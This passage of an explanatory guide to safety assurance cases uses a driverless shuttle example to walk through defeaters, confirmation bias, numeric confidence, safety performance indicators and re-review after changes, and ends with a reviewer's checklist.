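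Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens to one. It can start as a vague doubt attached to any part of the argument. Until someone has investigated it, that part and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, up to the top-level claim. For the shuttle, the steps might be these:

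1. A reviewer notices that the last row of the table covers dry and wet roads only, and attaches the doubt "The calculation leaves out ice."
2. An engineer does the missing calculation. At 7 m/s, the shuttle travels 3.5 metres before it brakes and 25.0 metres while braking, and eight missed frames add up to 5.6 metres. The total is 34.1 metres, so the defeater is correct.
3. A colleague challenges the defeater with a second one, that the council grits the road, which raises friction to at least 0.15 and shortens the total to 25.8 metres. But the council's records show that it grits on only four freezing mornings in five. The colleague's objection fails.
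4. The team lowers the speed limit for ice to 6 m/s. The shuttle now stops within 26.2 metres, even with eight misses.
5. The reviewer keeps the defeater in the case, with the new calculation as its refutation, so that the next engineer who wonders about ice finds the answer.

Each limit was reasonable by itself. Someone had derived the 7 m/s limit assuming the shuttle misses no frames, and someone else had derived the limit of eight missed frames assuming a dry road. Neither calculation would have revealed the problem without an argument that used both.

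A team can also accept a correct defeater as a residual risk if the risk is small enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts three categories of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby: doubt about the logic, about the evidence, and about steps that are logically valid but may not be sound in the context of use. It adds contextual doubt, which concerns outside factors the developer cannot control, and mentions monitoring in service as one way to manage doubts about the environment.

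### Notations and tables

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way to diagram assurance cases, has an extension for the same purpose. A special arrow marks a challenge to a claim or to a link between claims, and a large X marks a refuted claim. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN users rely on expert judgement to decide how far a successful challenge affects the claims above, whereas their own software works this out automatically. This is useful in a case with hundreds of claims, since people easily forget a consequence three levels up.

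Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, records limitations and counter-arguments in tables. A small team can do this without special software. For the shuttle, two rows might look like this:

| Claim | Limitation or counter-argument | Decision | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction on a dry road is at least 0.7 | Spilled fuel lowers it, and nothing on the shuttle detects fuel | Accepted. The route had three spills in ten years, each cleared within an hour, or about 1 in 15,000 operating hours | A fuel depot opens nearby, or two spills occur in one year |
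| The guard stops the shuttle in 99 of 100 detector failures | The team has only 40 recorded failures to test it on. It passed all 40, but the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 7% | Not accepted. The team needs about 300 such recordings without a guard failure | |

The second row is written down so that the whole braking argument has to wait until that gap is closed. If a developer can't wait for 300 recordings, the honest alternative is to claim less, for example by running the shuttle more slowly.

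### Confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases for years. The best-known example is the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft, which Charles Haddon-Cave examined in the official review after one was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the underlying problem as a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

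Leveson (2014) prefers a prescribed process, arguing in the mailing-list message *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* that following one isn't subject to confirmation bias because nobody selects which information the regulator receives. Peter Ladkin disagreed on the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. The assessors he respects mostly work with safety cases, and he sees no systematic bias in how they judge them. He does see biases caused by regulation, and gives the example of a standard with weak requirements for accepting old software as "proven in use". His view of the assessors is one expert's impression of his colleagues, so it carries limited weight. His point about standards is stronger, since a prescribed process can pass its authors' oversights on to everyone who follows it. There is also little settled process to prescribe for learned components.

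Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop safety-case methods themselves, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write the case at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and states that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

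Defeaters are the main countermeasure, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful use on real systems, which show that engineers can apply the method but not that it helps them find more errors. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0, still list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among its limitations. A biased author may also write only defeaters that are easy to refute. Language models could supply objections that are less affected by the author's bias, and *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience with generating defeaters this way. Someone who knows the system would still have to separate the relevant objections from those that would apply to any vehicle.

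Few companies have any estimate of how many errors their reviewers miss, but a company can get a rough one with little effort by planting errors in a copy of the case. Suppose the reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the case contained about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, and the reviewers missed about six. This estimate is probably too low, because subtle errors are harder to invent and so the planted ones tend to be easier to find.

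### Confidence expressed as a number

Several researchers have proposed methods for calculating how much confidence to place in an argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA. They varied the inputs to the inventors' own examples and got implausible results.

In one example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. Other methods average confidence over sub-claims. Sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without new evidence. Graydon and Holloway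 knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, since the methods' inventors usually offered an illustrative example rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that these problems mostly come from applying numbers to unsound arguments. In their method, reviewers first resolve the defeaters and judge whether every claim is true. This excludes arguments with a 50% sub-claim or an almost certainly incomplete hazard list before any confidence is calculated. They also multiply the result by the confidence that the hazard list is complete. The hazard example then gives a more sensible 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. They consider the splitting example contrived, because smaller bodies of evidence would each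 deserve less confidence.

The reply is convincing for extreme cases but doesn't settle intermediate ones. Ten sub-claims at 95% and one at 80% average 93.6%, but the arithmetic doesn't determine whether 80% is enough to count as true. Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend their earlier calculations for general use, because these produced very low confidence in almost any large argument. They hope the new method will ease practitioners' doubts about numbers, which surveys have documented, but they offer no experiment either. Expressing confidence in words has problems too, and they recall that people understood the "fair chance" given to the Bay of Pigs invasion in different ways.

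One of their formulas is useful even with rough inputs. If P is the probability that the argument is right, the overall risk is

R = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

The shuttle's argument gives a risk of 2 in a million approaches. If the argument is wrong because the guard fails whenever the detector does, the risk is about 100 in a million. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3 in a million. With 90% confidence, it is about 12 in a million, of which 10 comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Like the discounted recall figure, the result mainly helps the team decide what to investigate next.

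### An indicator that can overturn a claim

An argument that was right at approval can become wrong without any change to the software. *Advanced Traceability* describes a series of accidents on the New York underground in the 1970s. The signalling software relied on a stopping distance that had once been correct, but trains had since become heavier and needed more distance to stop.

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, the number of hard braking events becomes an indicator only when someone states which claim would be false if the number rose above a certain value.

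The shuttle's detector may miss more than eight frames in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. If it makes 2,000 approaches a month, a detector exactly at this limit produces 0.2 such events a month on average. The chance of two or more in one month is

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 1.8%

The team can set the threshold at two events in a month. A single event leads to an investigation, and a second overturns the detector claim, and with it the braking requirement and the top-level claim. The team should prepare its response beforehand. At 8 m/s, the shuttle can miss 22 frames and still stop within 30 metres on a wet road, so the operator can impose an 8 m/s limit the same day and keep the service running. The lower limit for ice would still apply.

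This indicator reacts slowly. If the detector became five times worse than its limit, the shuttle would run for almost four months on average before a month with two events. Counting milder events also helps. Suppose the detector missed more than four frames in 1 of 500 approaches during approval tests, which is equivalent to four times a month. A threshold of ten would then give a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months, but if the rate rose fivefold, the count would almost certainly exceed the threshold in the first month. This count can't overturn the claim by itself, because short and long runs of misses may have different causes.

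How the team collects the data matters as much as the threshold. If the team counts misses only for people the detector eventually found, the count will omit the worst failures, in which the detector never reports a person at all. The team therefore needs a second source, such as the lidar recordings, to identify these cases.

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which connect the argument to operating data so that developers can revise it throughout the system's life. Software could mark the detector claim as unsupported as soon as the count reaches two, but it couldn't detect that the case lacks a claim about horses, so people still have to read incident reports.

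### Widening the domain and re-arguing after a change

Developers can collect evidence at low risk during early operation. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets its limit takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure, which is 15 months for one shuttle or three months for a fleet of five. If the fleet runs at 8 m/s during that time, the shuttles can tolerate 22 misses per approach, and the team can count every approach with more than eight. Images may blur more at 13 m/s, so the team also needs trials at that speed on a closed track before it raises the speed limit.

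The team should relax one limit at a time, for instance speed first, then rain, then darkness. If misses increase after the team introduces rain and darkness together, the team won't know which limit to restore. An attendant on board makes an early stage safer only if someone checks that the attendant is watching, as the Tempe crash showed. Each time the attendant intervenes, the team should replay the recording to determine what the shuttle would have done alone. Otherwise, a good safety record from that stage will partly reflect the attendant's interventions.

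The same satisfaction argument shows what to examine again after a change:

| Change | Parts of the argument to reopen | Parts that usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| The team retrains the detector | Detector and guard | Speed, brakes, friction |
| A company starts renting out electric scooters | Detector and guard, including what counts as a person in the test data | Brakes, friction |
| The council resurfaces the road | Friction, and the speed limits derived from it; detector, if the new surface reflects more light | Brake response time |

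Retraining the detector means reopening the guard's claim too, which is easy to forget because the guard itself hasn't changed. The guard's figure of 99 in 100 came from approaches in which the old detector failed. The new detector fails in different approaches, and the guard may perform less well in those.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues divide their template for changes into three claims: that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The last claim matters for a company that updates its vehicles wirelessly, because a reliable new detector on half the fleet is of little use if the other half still runs the old detector with the new speed limits.

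### Who accepts what remains

Some doubts will remain, and somebody has to decide to operate despite them. The developer's engineers should describe and estimate these doubts but shouldn't accept them alone, because they want the project to succeed. A named senior person at the operator who has the authority to stop the service should sign for each one. The body that permits the service should receive the whole list, including the criterion the operator used to judge each risk acceptable.

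For each doubt, the record should contain the following:

- the doubt in plain words and the claim it affects
- the evidence, the estimate and who made it
- any disagreement, in the words of the person who disagrees
- the event that would reopen the decision, and a date on which it lapses anyway

The assurance case should record disagreement because a single number can hide it. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. A lapse date means someone has to look at the fuel spills again next year, even if nobody has reported one.

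### A reviewer's checklist, in order of use

1. Read the top-level claim and ask the team which result would prove it false.
2. Read the list of doubts before the argument. If it is empty, or every defeater was refuted at the first attempt, the team has probably not searched seriously.
3. Choose the few trace links on which most of the risk depends. For each, try to describe a situation in which all the lower-level claims are true and the higher one is false.
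4. Recalculate the numbers on those links at the edge of every permitted condition, with all the permitted errors at once. The shuttle's ice problem appears at this step.
5. Check that the evidence belongs to the model, camera and operating domain now in use.
6. Compare the assumptions with operators' logs, maintenance records and complaints from the public.
7. Attach new defeaters and have someone other than the argument's author investigate them.
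8. Ask who reads each safety performance indicator, which claim it can overturn and what happens that day. Then enter a false value above the threshold in a test copy of the system and see whether anyone reacts.
9. Check who accepted each remaining doubt, and whether the acceptance has lapsed.
10. After every change, ask for the list of reopened claims and return to step 3 for each of them.
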